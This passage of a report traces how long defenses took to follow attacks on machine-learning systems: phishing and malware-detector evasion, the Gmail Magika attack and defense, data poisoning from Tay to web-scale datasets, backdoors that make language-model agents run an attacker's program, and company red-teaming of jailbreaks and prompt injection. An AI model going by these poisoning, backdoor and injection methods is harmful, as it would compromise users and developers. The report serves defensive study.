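An invented example shows why a company might then see little value in a robust classifier. Suppose each of the first three layers stops 80% of a spammer's posts and the content classifier misses 90% of adversarial images. About 0.7% of the posts would appear (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.9). A robust classifier that missed 45% would reduce this to about 0.4%. If it also wrongly removed one more honest post in a hundred, the company would probably consider it worse than the original.

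Apruzzese and colleagues explain how the layered defense works, but they give no real figures for how much each layer stops, so its effectiveness can't be judged from their account. Multiplying the layers' failure rates also assumes that the layers fail independently.

### Looking for adversarial examples in phishing

The second case was a commercial detector that uses images of web pages to find phishing pages, which imitate a company's site to steal passwords. In July 2022 it analyzed hundreds of thousands of pages. The researchers focused on those imitating the 40 most targeted websites. The detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 of these pages, which it sent to human analysts.

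Two of the researchers went through these pages looking for possible adversarial examples. They stopped after finding 100 candidates in about 4,600 pages. The other 4,500 or so were unlike anything in the detector's training data for ordinary reasons, such as a company's new logo.

On most of the 100 candidate pages, the phishers used simple tricks. They altered the company name in the logo on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped images on 20. They also stretched the logo, used a different one, or left out the logo or the company's name. Some pages combined several tricks. Many of these tricks stop software from reading the text in an image, and phishers have been doing that for decades.

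The researchers concluded that the attackers probably did not use gradient calculations to make these pages. They said they could not be certain, because an educated guess can produce a similar page and only the attacker could confirm which method was used.

The way they chose the pages also limits the conclusion. They looked only at pages the detector was uncertain about, but a gradient attack can make a model confidently wrong, as Goodfellow's did. A phishing page that the detector was confident was harmless would never have reached the analysts. And since the researchers picked the candidates by eye, they could have missed changes too small to see. The study is good evidence that simple tricks are common and sometimes work, but much weaker evidence that sophisticated attacks are absent.

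The researchers also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. "Evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. Evasions go unreported if the victim doesn't notice them, so these numbers understate the problem by an unknown amount. They may also include cases that weren't attacks, since the database now has an entry for Pearce and Landers' code, which was a demonstration. Still, the results don't support a 2020 prediction by the research firm Gartner that 30% of cyberattacks in 2022 would use adversarial examples, data poisoning or stolen models.

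### A contest, and what researchers studied

A 2021 contest showed how people evade detectors when they have time and a reason to use few queries. The organizers gave contestants ten phishing pages and seven detectors. Contestants could change a page's code as long as the page looked the same in a browser, and each detector returned a probability that the page was phishing. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors.

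| Final rank | Queries | What is known about the team's work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Two scientists from the security company Kaspersky; finished on day 42, the last day |
| 2 | 343 | Led before the Kaspersky team's final submission |
| 3 | 608 | One person; finished on day 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | Probably automated, with little human effort |

The Kaspersky team had planned to build a copy of the detectors, which takes many queries. When it saw that the leader had used only a few hundred, it relied on its knowledge of how web pages work instead. Researchers often judge attacks by the number of queries they need, and the Kaspersky solution used the fewest. But it took two people until the last day, so a criminal paying for labor might prefer the method that finished fourth. The two did spend part of that time waiting to see what others did.

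Academic researchers mostly studied other problems. Apruzzese and colleagues read all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defenses against those attacks, from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021.

| Feature | Share of the 88 papers |
|---|---|
| Study only deep learning | 89% |
| Run experiments on standard research benchmarks | 80% |
| Use image data | 63% |
| Consider evasion | 52% |
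| Experiment on a real machine-learning system | 20% |
| Never mention costs or economics | 27% |
| Study malware, phishing or intrusion detection | 5% |

Only 24 of the papers considered defenses. The 5% for malware, phishing and intrusion amounts to about four papers in three years, in areas where companies already faced people trying to evade their detectors. Apruzzese and colleagues argued that the field as a whole left gaps, partly because companies rarely let outsiders study their systems, but they did not call the individual papers wrong. They asked researchers to estimate the costs to attackers and defenders, including people's time, and asked companies to publish at least an outline of how their systems fit together.

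### When other controls are enough

The argument against deploying robust models is that attackers have easier methods and often can't see the model or its scores, and that other controls catch much of what gets past the model. Robust training also makes a model less accurate in everyday use, even if the attack it is meant to prevent never comes. On this view, a company can reasonably leave its classifier undefended.

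For cars, this depends heavily on which controls are present. Tesla's reply on the lane stickers relied entirely on an attentive driver, which a driverless car doesn't have. McAfee's Steve Povolny thought attackers were unlikely to bother before cars became fully autonomous, and hoped that manufacturers would have fixed such flaws by then. Missy Cummings, then a robotics professor at Duke University, was more worried because an attacker needs access only to the road, not to the car's computer.

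The simple methods that attackers prefer are also a reason to doubt the argument. McAfee's researchers needed a computed attack to discover that the camera was vulnerable, but anyone with tape could repeat the final version. Once a specialist has found a weakness and published a simple way to exploit it, the difficulty of the original calculation no longer protects anyone. CERT similarly warned that unsophisticated attackers could disguise any program they had from Cylance.

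In the best test so far, researchers used a gradient attack to try to get past the other controls already in place at Gmail. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, October 2025) reported the results. All ten authors listed Google or Google DeepMind as their affiliation, and they had Gmail's permission in advance. The study therefore counts as red-team work, although one author, Nicholas Carlini, had helped break the academic defenses of 2018.

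### How the Gmail attack worked

Gmail receives too many attachments to run every malware scanner on every file. It first looks for signatures of known malware. Then several tools identify the type of file, and a scanner specialized in that type examines it. One of these tools, Magika, is a neural network that reads up to 1,536 bytes from the beginning, middle and end of a file. If Magika mistakes a PDF for a Windows program, the PDF may go to a scanner that isn't designed to detect malware in PDFs.

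Google had released Magika as free software, and Gmail was using the same version, so an attacker could compute gradients on their own computer without sending Gmail any test messages. Magika's developers had said openly that they hadn't designed it to resist such attacks, but Gmail adopted it because it identified many file types more accurately than older tools.

The researchers looked for bytes they could change without breaking the file, such as those in comments. In seven common formats, changing at most 13 bytes fooled Magika 90% of the time. With more changes, they always succeeded. They then sent a malicious PDF through Gmail to another of their accounts, and it arrived.

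The other controls made the attack harder. Gmail blocks some file types and uses the file name's extension to choose a scanner for others, so the attack worked only on a file without its usual extension, which some computers won't open properly. The researchers also picked a PDF that popular antivirus programs didn't detect and disguised it from older file-identification tools. They showed that an attack was possible under these conditions, but they didn't show that most malware could get through.

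### The defense that Gmail adopted

The researchers first tried adversarial training, which had survived the tests of 2018. Training against changes of up to 10 bytes reduced Magika's accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training against 15 bytes reduced it to below 90%. An attacker who changed more bytes than the model had trained on still succeeded almost every time. On a service as large as Gmail, losing two percentage points of accuracy would affect an enormous number of files, so the researchers didn't pursue adversarial training.

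Keeping a separately trained version of a model secret was free but gave limited protection. Attacks that changed 10 bytes and were computed on one version fooled another 35% of the time. An attacker could succeed much more often by training several versions and looking for changes that fooled all of them.

The version Google deployed scrambles the bytes before they reach the model, using a secret key and a single round of AES, a standard encryption method. One round preserves enough of the patterns in the bytes for the model to learn from, whereas full encryption would hide them. An attacker without the key can't reproduce the scrambled input, so gradients computed on a copy of the model are of little use for attacking the real one. Scrambling adds less than a millionth of a second per file and has little effect on accuracy.

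| Version of Magika | What the attacker has | Bytes changed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public version, used in Gmail before the study | The exact model | 13 | 90% |
| Same design, retrained and kept secret | One imitation | 10 | 35% |
| Scrambled with a secret key | 512 imitations with other keys | 50 | 20% |

Part of the improvement between the first and last rows, the usual before-and-after comparison, comes from secrecy alone, because the attacker has the exact model in the first row but not in the last. The scrambling evidently adds a good deal, since attackers using 512 imitations and changing 50 bytes achieved less against the scrambled version than attackers using one imitation and changing 10 bytes did against the version that was only secret.

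Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that the defense would fail the 2018 standard for an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Someone who obtained the key, or who could send the real model enough test files, might still succeed. Even random changes can fool it if there are enough of them. The aim was only to stop Magika from being the easiest part of Gmail's defenses to attack, which is close to the system-wide approach that Eykholt and colleagues had asked for in 2024.

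Gmail's experience weakens the argument that other controls suffice, for two reasons. First, Magika helped choose which scanner would run, so fooling it also disabled a later control. The layers therefore did not fail independently, unlike in the multiplication for Facebook. Second, the model was public, so an attacker could prepare the file in private, and limiting automated queries would not have helped. Leaving a model undefended is much easier to justify when the model is hidden and makes only the last of several separate checks.

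The study also supports the view that companies decide whether to deploy a defense based on its drawbacks. Google's researchers turned down a well-tested defense that lowered accuracy by two points, and Google adopted a new one that had almost no drawbacks. The researchers reported no criminal use of the attack, so a company doesn't necessarily wait for a real incident if the fix has few enough drawbacks.

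### The lag since 2013

Nasr and colleagues report that the new version was running in Gmail by the time they published, but they don't say when it was introduced. The lag was therefore at most 11 years and 10 months from Szegedy and colleagues' paper of December 2013, or 12 years and 1 month from Biggio's conference paper of September 2013.

Whether this is the class lag depends on what counts as a class mitigation. If Cylance's changes of July 2019 count, the lag is only five years and seven months. CERT judged that the changes made similar attacks harder, but they mainly addressed one weakness, and nobody has published a test of the patched model against a new attack. Mobileye's newer camera might also count, but McAfee's brief test can't show whether Mobileye had added a defense or just built a better camera.

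Gmail's defense has the best evidence behind it, but only for attacks prepared on a copy of the model, not for those aimed directly at the real one. If the definition is read strictly, so that every form of the attack must become harder, none of the three qualifies. The lag would then not have ended after almost 13 years.

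## 2016 to 2026: data poisoning, from chatbots to training sets drawn from the web

Some attacks get a response much faster than adversarial examples did. On Wednesday, March 23, 2016, Microsoft released Tay, an experimental Twitter chatbot. Its website said that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Users fed it racist and sexist remarks, it began posting similar ones, and Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours. On Thursday the company blamed "a coordinated effort by some users", as eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reported. Microsoft's head of research apologized on Friday, according to *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016).

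Tay would repeat a message if a user asked it to, and Neowin reported that some of its hateful posts came from this feature. Those posts were not data poisoning, because repeating a message involves no learning. But eWeek described Tay moving from parroting users to writing offensive posts of its own, which suggests that the conversations had changed its later behavior.

Microsoft could take Tay offline quickly because it was an experiment that few people depended on, but doing so didn't fix it. On March 30 Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter during a test, and it posted about drugs before Microsoft shut it down again, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

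Google can't switch off Gmail's spam filter when people abuse it. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, wrote that advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam" to mislead the filter. Bursztein, who worked on Google's defenses against abuse, counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. He recommended three precautions:

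- Limit how much of the training data a small group of users or internet addresses can supply.
- Run the newly trained filter alongside the old one on the same mail, and compare their answers.
- Launch a new version only if it correctly sorts a fixed collection of known attacks and normal messages.

The third precaution resembles the defense that the Berkeley group tested in 2008, after Nelson and colleagues made SpamBayes useless by controlling 1% of its training messages. Spammers can get around the first precaution by buying more accounts, and Bursztein described a busy black market in them. He didn't say when Gmail adopted any of these precautions, how fast Google responded to the four attempts, or whether any of the precautions worked. If all three were in place when he wrote, a large spam filter had a class mitigation for poisoning at most about ten years after the Berkeley paper.

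### A mark that changes the answer

Tay's users made no effort to hide what they had done. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears in an input. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) of New York University showed how someone could plant one in an image-recognition network. They were concerned about companies that download a finished model or pay someone else to train one.

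The attacker copies some of the training images, adds a small mark (the trigger) to each copy and gives the copies a false label. When trained on the originals and the copies together, the network learns to do its normal task but to give the false answer whenever the trigger is present. In the traffic-sign network, the researchers found groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was present.

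| Task and trigger | Accuracy without the trigger, honest network | Accuracy without the trigger, backdoored network | Triggered images given the attacker's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read each handwritten digit as the next one up; bright pixels in a corner | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Read stop signs as speed limits; yellow square | 90.0% | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Read stop signs as speed limits; picture of a bomb | 90.0% | 87.1% | 94.2% |
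| Read stop signs as speed limits; picture of a flower | 90.0% | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The researchers also put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labeled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

A buyer who tested these networks on ordinary images would probably have accepted most of them. The bomb version might have made a buyer suspicious if they checked each type of sign separately, because its accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%.

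Retraining on clean data didn't remove the backdoor. The researchers retrained the last layers of a backdoored US network to recognize Swedish signs. The new network was 74.9% accurate on ordinary images but only 61.6% accurate on images with the trigger.

The attacker in this scenario controls the entire training process. The digit attack still worked when altered images made up only 10% of the training set, but 10% of a modern collection of 400 million images would be 40 million. An outsider could poison such a collection only if a much smaller share were enough and they had a way to get their images in.

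### Sixty dollars' worth of a dataset

In February 2023, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues posted *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, which described two ways to poison datasets drawn from the web. The paper counts as academic work because it studies datasets in general, although seven of its nine authors worked at companies. One of the seven, Will Pearce, had copied Proofpoint's spam filter in 2019 as an independent hacker.

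The first way to poison a dataset exploits how researchers share large image collections. Hosting hundreds of millions of pictures is expensive and raises copyright and privacy problems, so the maintainer usually publishes only a list of web addresses with a caption for each image. Users download the pictures from those addresses, sometimes years later. If a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, someone else can register the name and put a different picture at the old address, which the list still pairs with the original caption.

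The researchers checked ten datasets in 2022. In each, between 0.29% and 6.48% of the images were on expired domains, and older datasets generally had a higher share. COYO-700M was already exposed on its release date because some domains had expired during the nearly year-long process of compiling it.

At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of COYO-700M or of another collection, LAION-400M, for $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. To test whether so few could matter, the researchers replaced 1,000 images in a copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. In 60% of attempts, the model gave a particular image the wrong label they had chosen. In a second test, they made a safety filter flag a chosen image as unsuitable for work more than 90% of the time. Both tests assumed a larger budget of $1,000, because the attacker needs images whose existing captions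 suit the attack.

The attack only affects people who download the images after the domain changes hands. To count them, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and recorded the requests that arrived. They served no images but identified more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already used the attack and found none.

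The second way in is through Wikipedia, which many developers use to train language models. Wikipedia doesn't allow automated programs to copy its live pages, so developers download snapshots that it publishes twice a month. Making a snapshot of the English edition takes nearly a day. The software goes through the articles in a fixed order, so an outsider can usually predict to within about half an hour when it will reach a given page.

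Volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, but the snapshot keeps a malicious edit made just before the software copies the page, even if a volunteer deletes it minutes later. The researchers estimated from 18 months of editing records that an attacker who chose the best moment could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles. In the other languages they examined, the estimates ranged from about 1% to 25%. Wikipedia would probably block anyone who tried this on such a scale, so the real figures would be lower. The researchers made no edits themselves.

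### Checksums and what they miss

Carlini and colleagues notified the maintainers of all ten datasets and told researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, about the snapshots. They recommended adding checksums to image lists. A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and even a tiny change to the file changes the code. The maintainer publishes a checksum for each image, and the downloading program discards any image that doesn't match.

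Four datasets from LAION, a nonprofit, and two from Google, CC3M and CC12M, adopted the recommendation. The researchers also added an optional check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they had recorded. They give no adoption dates, but the paper appeared at a conference in May 2024, so the lag was at most 15 months. However, three datasets released after the first version of the paper had no checksums.

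Publishing checksums also achieves little if nobody verifies them. Two older collections of face images, PubFig and FaceScrub, already had checksums, but nearly all the programs people used to download the images ignored them.

Checking has a price as well, because websites often resize or re-encode pictures for innocent reasons. The researchers compared a 2018 download of CC3M with the images available in 2023:

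| Images in CC3M | Number |
|---|---|
| In the 2018 download | 3.3 million |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million |
| Still online and matching the original checksum | 1.1 million |

A strict check would therefore discard about 62% of the images still available, most of which are presumably harmless. A looser type of checksum tolerates small changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to pass it.

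A checksum only shows that a file hasn't changed since the maintainer recorded the checksum. It offers no protection if the file was already malicious or the maintainer is dishonest, and it doesn't help with general crawls of the web, for which no trusted original exists.

For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day and applying corrections from trusted editors before release. They estimated that a one-day wait would catch 90% of malicious edits, compared with 50% for a five-minute wait. Edits that look correct to a human editor would still get through. Wikimedia acknowledged the problem, but the paper doesn't report any change to the snapshots.

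### Why 250 documents may be enough

Language models get most of their knowledge from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which they learn to predict text taken largely from the web. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1%, to poison a model. On that assumption, larger models would be safer because developers train them on more text, so an attacker would have to plant more of it.

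Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They worked at the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, mostly on 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for getting the best model from a given amount of computation. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, averaging 1,680 tokens each, into each training set. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

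The backdoor was deliberately harmless, meant only to make the model produce gibberish when a prompt contained the trigger. The next table compares 250 documents with a fixed 0.1% of the training data.

| Parameters | Training text | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | About 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.001% | About 24,000 |
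| 7 billion | 140 billion tokens | 0.0003% | About 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | About 155,000 |

The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but at none with 100. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of 50 meant noticeably worse text, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every size. The smallest models were the least affected. A likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the extra clean text.

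The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in two other tests. In one, the researchers continued pretraining an existing model and taught it to switch from English to German when the trigger appeared. In the other, they fine-tuned finished models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. For one of those models, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

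The result has limits. The largest model was small compared with commercial chatbots, and developers often use far more than 20 tokens per parameter. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), which examined how corrupted text harms a model's general performance, found that sensitivity to poisoning changes as training progresses, so a count measured at 20 tokens per parameter may not hold at other ratios. The pretraining experiments also stopped before post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. The backdoor in the language-switching model gradually weakened when training continued on clean text.

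In its account of the study, Anthropic argues that poisoning is "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the documents first and the developer can inspect them afterward. It adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any text into a training set, rather than writing enough of it. Researchers tested both points the following year.

### Follow-up studies in 2026

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that text planted in a web page's comments would reach a training set. They simulated the planting on stored copies of web pages instead of posting anything, and multiplied three probabilities:

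P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(text extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

= 3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker picking pages at random would have to try roughly 190,000 of them to get 250 into the data. That is a lot of work for one person but feasible for the automated networks that already spread spam. The filters were designed to remove low-quality pages and evaluate each page as a whole, so they aren't designed to catch one malicious comment on a good page. The estimate comes from a single public set of filters, and leading developers may use stricter ones.

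Poisoned training data can lose most of its effect by the time a model is finished. Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favored one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When this text made up 0.1% of the training data, the largest model's preference for the favored company rose from 52.5% to 71.5%. After further training on clean examples of following instructions, its preference was only 2.6 points higher than an unpoisoned model's. Smaller models kept more of the effect.

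Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behavior in models that went through every stage of training. The finished models were agents that run commands on a user's computer, and the backdoor was meant to make them download and run an attacker's program. With 250 poisoned documents, models of three sizes, from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, never did so.

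This contradicts the 2025 result less directly than it appears to, because the new documents were only about 200 tokens long, so 250 of them contained roughly an eighth as much text as in the 2025 experiment. The closest match in total text is a run with 2,500 documents, in which the largest model gave the malicious command on 1.4% of prompts. Each test used a single training run, and the behavior was harder to learn than producing gibberish.

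At a 0.1% share, about half a million documents, the attack became much stronger. These figures are the percentage of prompts for which the agent gave the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts:

| Parameters | Trigger is an ordinary-looking file path | Trigger is a rare string of characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

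On a single attempt, the 4-billion-parameter model followed the ordinary trigger 50.9% of the time. It almost never gave the command without a trigger, and it performed as well as an unpoisoned model on normal tasks.

In this study larger models were more vulnerable, but Graf and colleagues found that post-training removed more of the poison from larger models. This is possibly because a general preference for Boeing can show up in many ordinary answers, which gives post-training more chances to correct it. Clean examples never contain a backdoor's trigger, so training on them may not remove the backdoor. This explanation is a guess, since the two studies also used different training methods and mostly different model sizes.

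*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that mixing clean data into a poisoned fine-tuning set can strengthen the poisoning's effect, at least in small models. If that holds more widely, developers can't assume that adding clean data will weaken the poisoning.

Together, these studies weaken the case that poisoning favors the defender. Developers who inspect their data would have to find nearly all of a few hundred or a few thousand poisoned documents among many millions, and some of them look ordinary. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to watch what an agent does, for example by running it in an isolated environment and asking a person to approve risky commands. These controls can stop a harmful command whatever caused it, but they don't help with a chatbot that has learned a false claim.

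This research doesn't show how often criminals poison language models. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset, and researchers ran the later experiments only on models they had trained or fine-tuned themselves. A successful backdoor might also go unreported for years, because nobody would notice it until someone used the trigger. Developers' defenses are hard to assess too. When Anthropic announced the 250-document study, it called for more research on defenses but didn't describe how it protects the training data for its Claude models.

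### From one day to no end date

| What attackers could poison | Start of the clock | Response | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Release, March 23, 2016 | Microsoft took it offline | Less than 1 day |
| Gmail's spam filter | First of four known attempts, late November 2017 | Google hasn't published a date | Unknown |
| Lists of image addresses | Publication, February 2023 | Six datasets added checksums by May 2024 | At most 15 months |
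| Text for pretraining | Publication of the Wikipedia attack, February 2023 | Partial defenses only | At least 3 years and 9 months |

The first row shows how quickly a company withdrew one product, and the last two show how long it took to get a defense against a kind of attack. Only the checksums come close to such a defense, and they protect only people who verify them.

The difference comes partly from who can fix the problem. Microsoft controlled Tay completely, and a dataset's maintainer can add checksums without anyone else's permission. But text for pretraining comes from millions of websites, and no single organization can check it at the source. Language models also take longer to repair. A maintainer can correct a list in an afternoon, but a developer who finds poison in a finished language model may have to retrain it from scratch.

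## 2018 to 2026: company red teams, bug bounties and public contests

Anthropic, like some other companies, publishes little about its own defenses. Whether a company learns of an attack from its own testers or from an outsider's report, it usually has a lot of control over what the public hears and when.

### Microsoft's red team

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. At first the team looked mainly for ordinary security flaws and for ways to evade older kinds of machine-learning models. Its work grew quickly after Microsoft began connecting language models to other software, starting with Bing Chat in February 2023. By October 2024 the team had tested over 100 generative AI products in more than 80 operations, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025).

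The testers start with a harm that a product could cause and work backward to the ways someone might cause it. They act as attackers or as ordinary users who run into trouble by accident. The red team only finds problems, and the product teams are responsible for fixing them. PyRIT, a free tool the red team developed, automates some of the work by generating variations of a prompt, sending them to a model and scoring the answers. Because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, repeated tests help the team estimate how often an attack works.

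One of the paper's eight lessons is that "you don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system". Bullwinkel and colleagues write that basic techniques "often" work as well as gradient-based attacks, and sometimes better. They give no success rates, so readers can't tell whether simple methods are enough in half of all cases or nearly all. They also recommend trying simple methods first, so their experience may partly reflect what they chose to try. Because some of their support comes from the phishing study by Apruzzese and colleagues, the two papers aren't fully independent evidence.

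Their examples show that simple methods can work. One model that accepted both text and images usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when the testers put the instructions in an image. In another operation, the testers combined several handwritten prompt injections to make an application run code and send out private user data. No single weakness would have been enough, and testing the model alone would probably have missed the problem.

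A third example had little to do with machine learning. A video-processing service used an outdated software component, which could have let an attacker reach Microsoft's internal systems through a malicious video file. The fix was to update the component and isolate it from the network. The paper's other four case studies don't describe a fix, and none of the five dates the discovery or the repair, so even this paper, the most detailed public account of a company red team, can't be used to calculate the lag between them.

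Bullwinkel and colleagues don't expect a complete solution. They advise developers to assume that a language model given untrusted text could produce any output. They hope prompt injection will become like the buffer overflow, a common memory error of the early 2000s that developers have largely controlled but not eliminated. Memory errors remained common for decades, however, which makes the comparison less reassuring.

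### Other companies' testers

Google publicly introduced its AI red team in July 2023. A study of Gmail by Google researchers is unusual because it describes both an attack on a product and the defense that followed.

Language model developers relied heavily on outsiders for their early tests. Anthropic paid crowd workers to attack its models and released nearly 39,000 of their attempts in August 2022. OpenAI had more than 50 outside specialists test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. Both exercises count as red-team work because the companies commissioned them. They mainly looked for harmful answers, so they add little to the history of the four attacks.

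Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, reviewed how the industry used the term "red-teaming" and found that its meaning was still unsettled. They thought such testing could be useful, but wrote that presenting it as a cure for every risk verged on "security theater". When companies don't publish their results, outsiders can't tell a thorough exercise from a superficial one.

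When companies keep findings secret, the public record can also show the wrong discoverer and date. If a company's red team finds an attack in March and a university group publishes it in September, the university gets the credit, and any measurement of how long the finding took to reach practice starts six months late. The company may have good reasons for secrecy, such as not wanting to help attackers before it has a fix.

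### What embedded evaluators may publish

In the fall of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models. Anthropic can't veto the team's reports, as Boero (2026) wrote in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. But it can require the team to remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

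A month later, OpenAI named four organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot looked much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the program but argued that it fell short of Altman's promise.

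| Evaluator | Arrangement | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside the company |

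Under its terms, Apollo can publish what its team learns from OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. Transluce has a similar right, and it will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but plans to publish some of what it learns.

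An early example of redaction is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published on November 5. It examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A committee of the British Parliament asked about the basis for the redactions. White (2026) replied for the company in a letter of December 4, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that the material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White refused to give the committee the full report, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

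These arrangements probably won't fill many of the gaps in the history of attacks. The evaluators are mainly studying whether models act against their developers' intentions and how AI affects research, and they aren't recording when red teams found or fixed particular flaws. The arrangements could still make a company's general account of its safeguards easier to trust, since METR and Apollo can report when a redaction affects a conclusion.

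### Which outside reports vendors accept

An outsider who finds a flaw needs to know where to send it and whether the vendor will treat it as a flaw. The startup Preamble privately reported prompt injection to OpenAI in 2022, before the attack had a name.

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) of the University of Edinburgh studied how vendors handle such reports. They took 264 companies from Gartner's lists of AI products and looked for each company's reporting rules on its website, on bug-bounty platforms and through search engines. They then searched the rules for AI terms and sorted the relevant passages by subject. Two researchers independently sorted the same 100 passages and mostly agreed.

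| What the vendor offers | Vendors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No public way to report a flaw | 96 | 36% |
| A way to report flaws, but no mention of AI flaws | 120 | 45% |
| Rules that mention AI flaws | 48 | 18% |

About 40% of the vendors ran a bug bounty, and 16% had formal reporting rules but paid nothing. The other vendors with a reporting channel offered little more than an email address. Model providers did better than average, with 48% mentioning AI flaws and only 8% having no channel. Among data-science platforms, 68% had no channel. Piao and colleagues suggest that attackers may find these products harder to reach than a public chatbot.

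Vendors that mentioned AI disagreed on which flaws counted. The next table shows how often they accepted the flaws named in their rules.

| Type of flaw | Times named | Times accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Data poisoning | 7 | 6 | 86% |
| Adversarial examples | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Inference attacks, such as membership inference | 5 | 4 | 80% |
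| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| Made-up answers ("hallucinations") | 7 | 1 | 14% |

The percentages are less reliable than they look. If one more vendor had rejected adversarial examples, the share accepting them would have dropped from 80% to 67%. The 71% figure for prompt injection leaves out every vendor whose rules don't name it. The ten acceptances come from at most ten vendors, about 4% of the 264.

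Vendors were most consistent when they described a flaw by its result, such as one customer seeing another's data. They also mostly accepted model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by studying its answers, as Pearce and Landers did with Proofpoint's spam filter. This is probably because extraction threatens the vendor's own property. Vendors much less often accepted jailbreaks and false answers, which are more likely to harm users or third parties.

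Piao and colleagues found 33 bug bounty programs that published what they paid for AI flaws. Twenty used the same rates as for ordinary flaws, nine usually paid more, and four paid less. No program paid more for an AI flaw than its top reward for an ordinary one.

### How the rules changed

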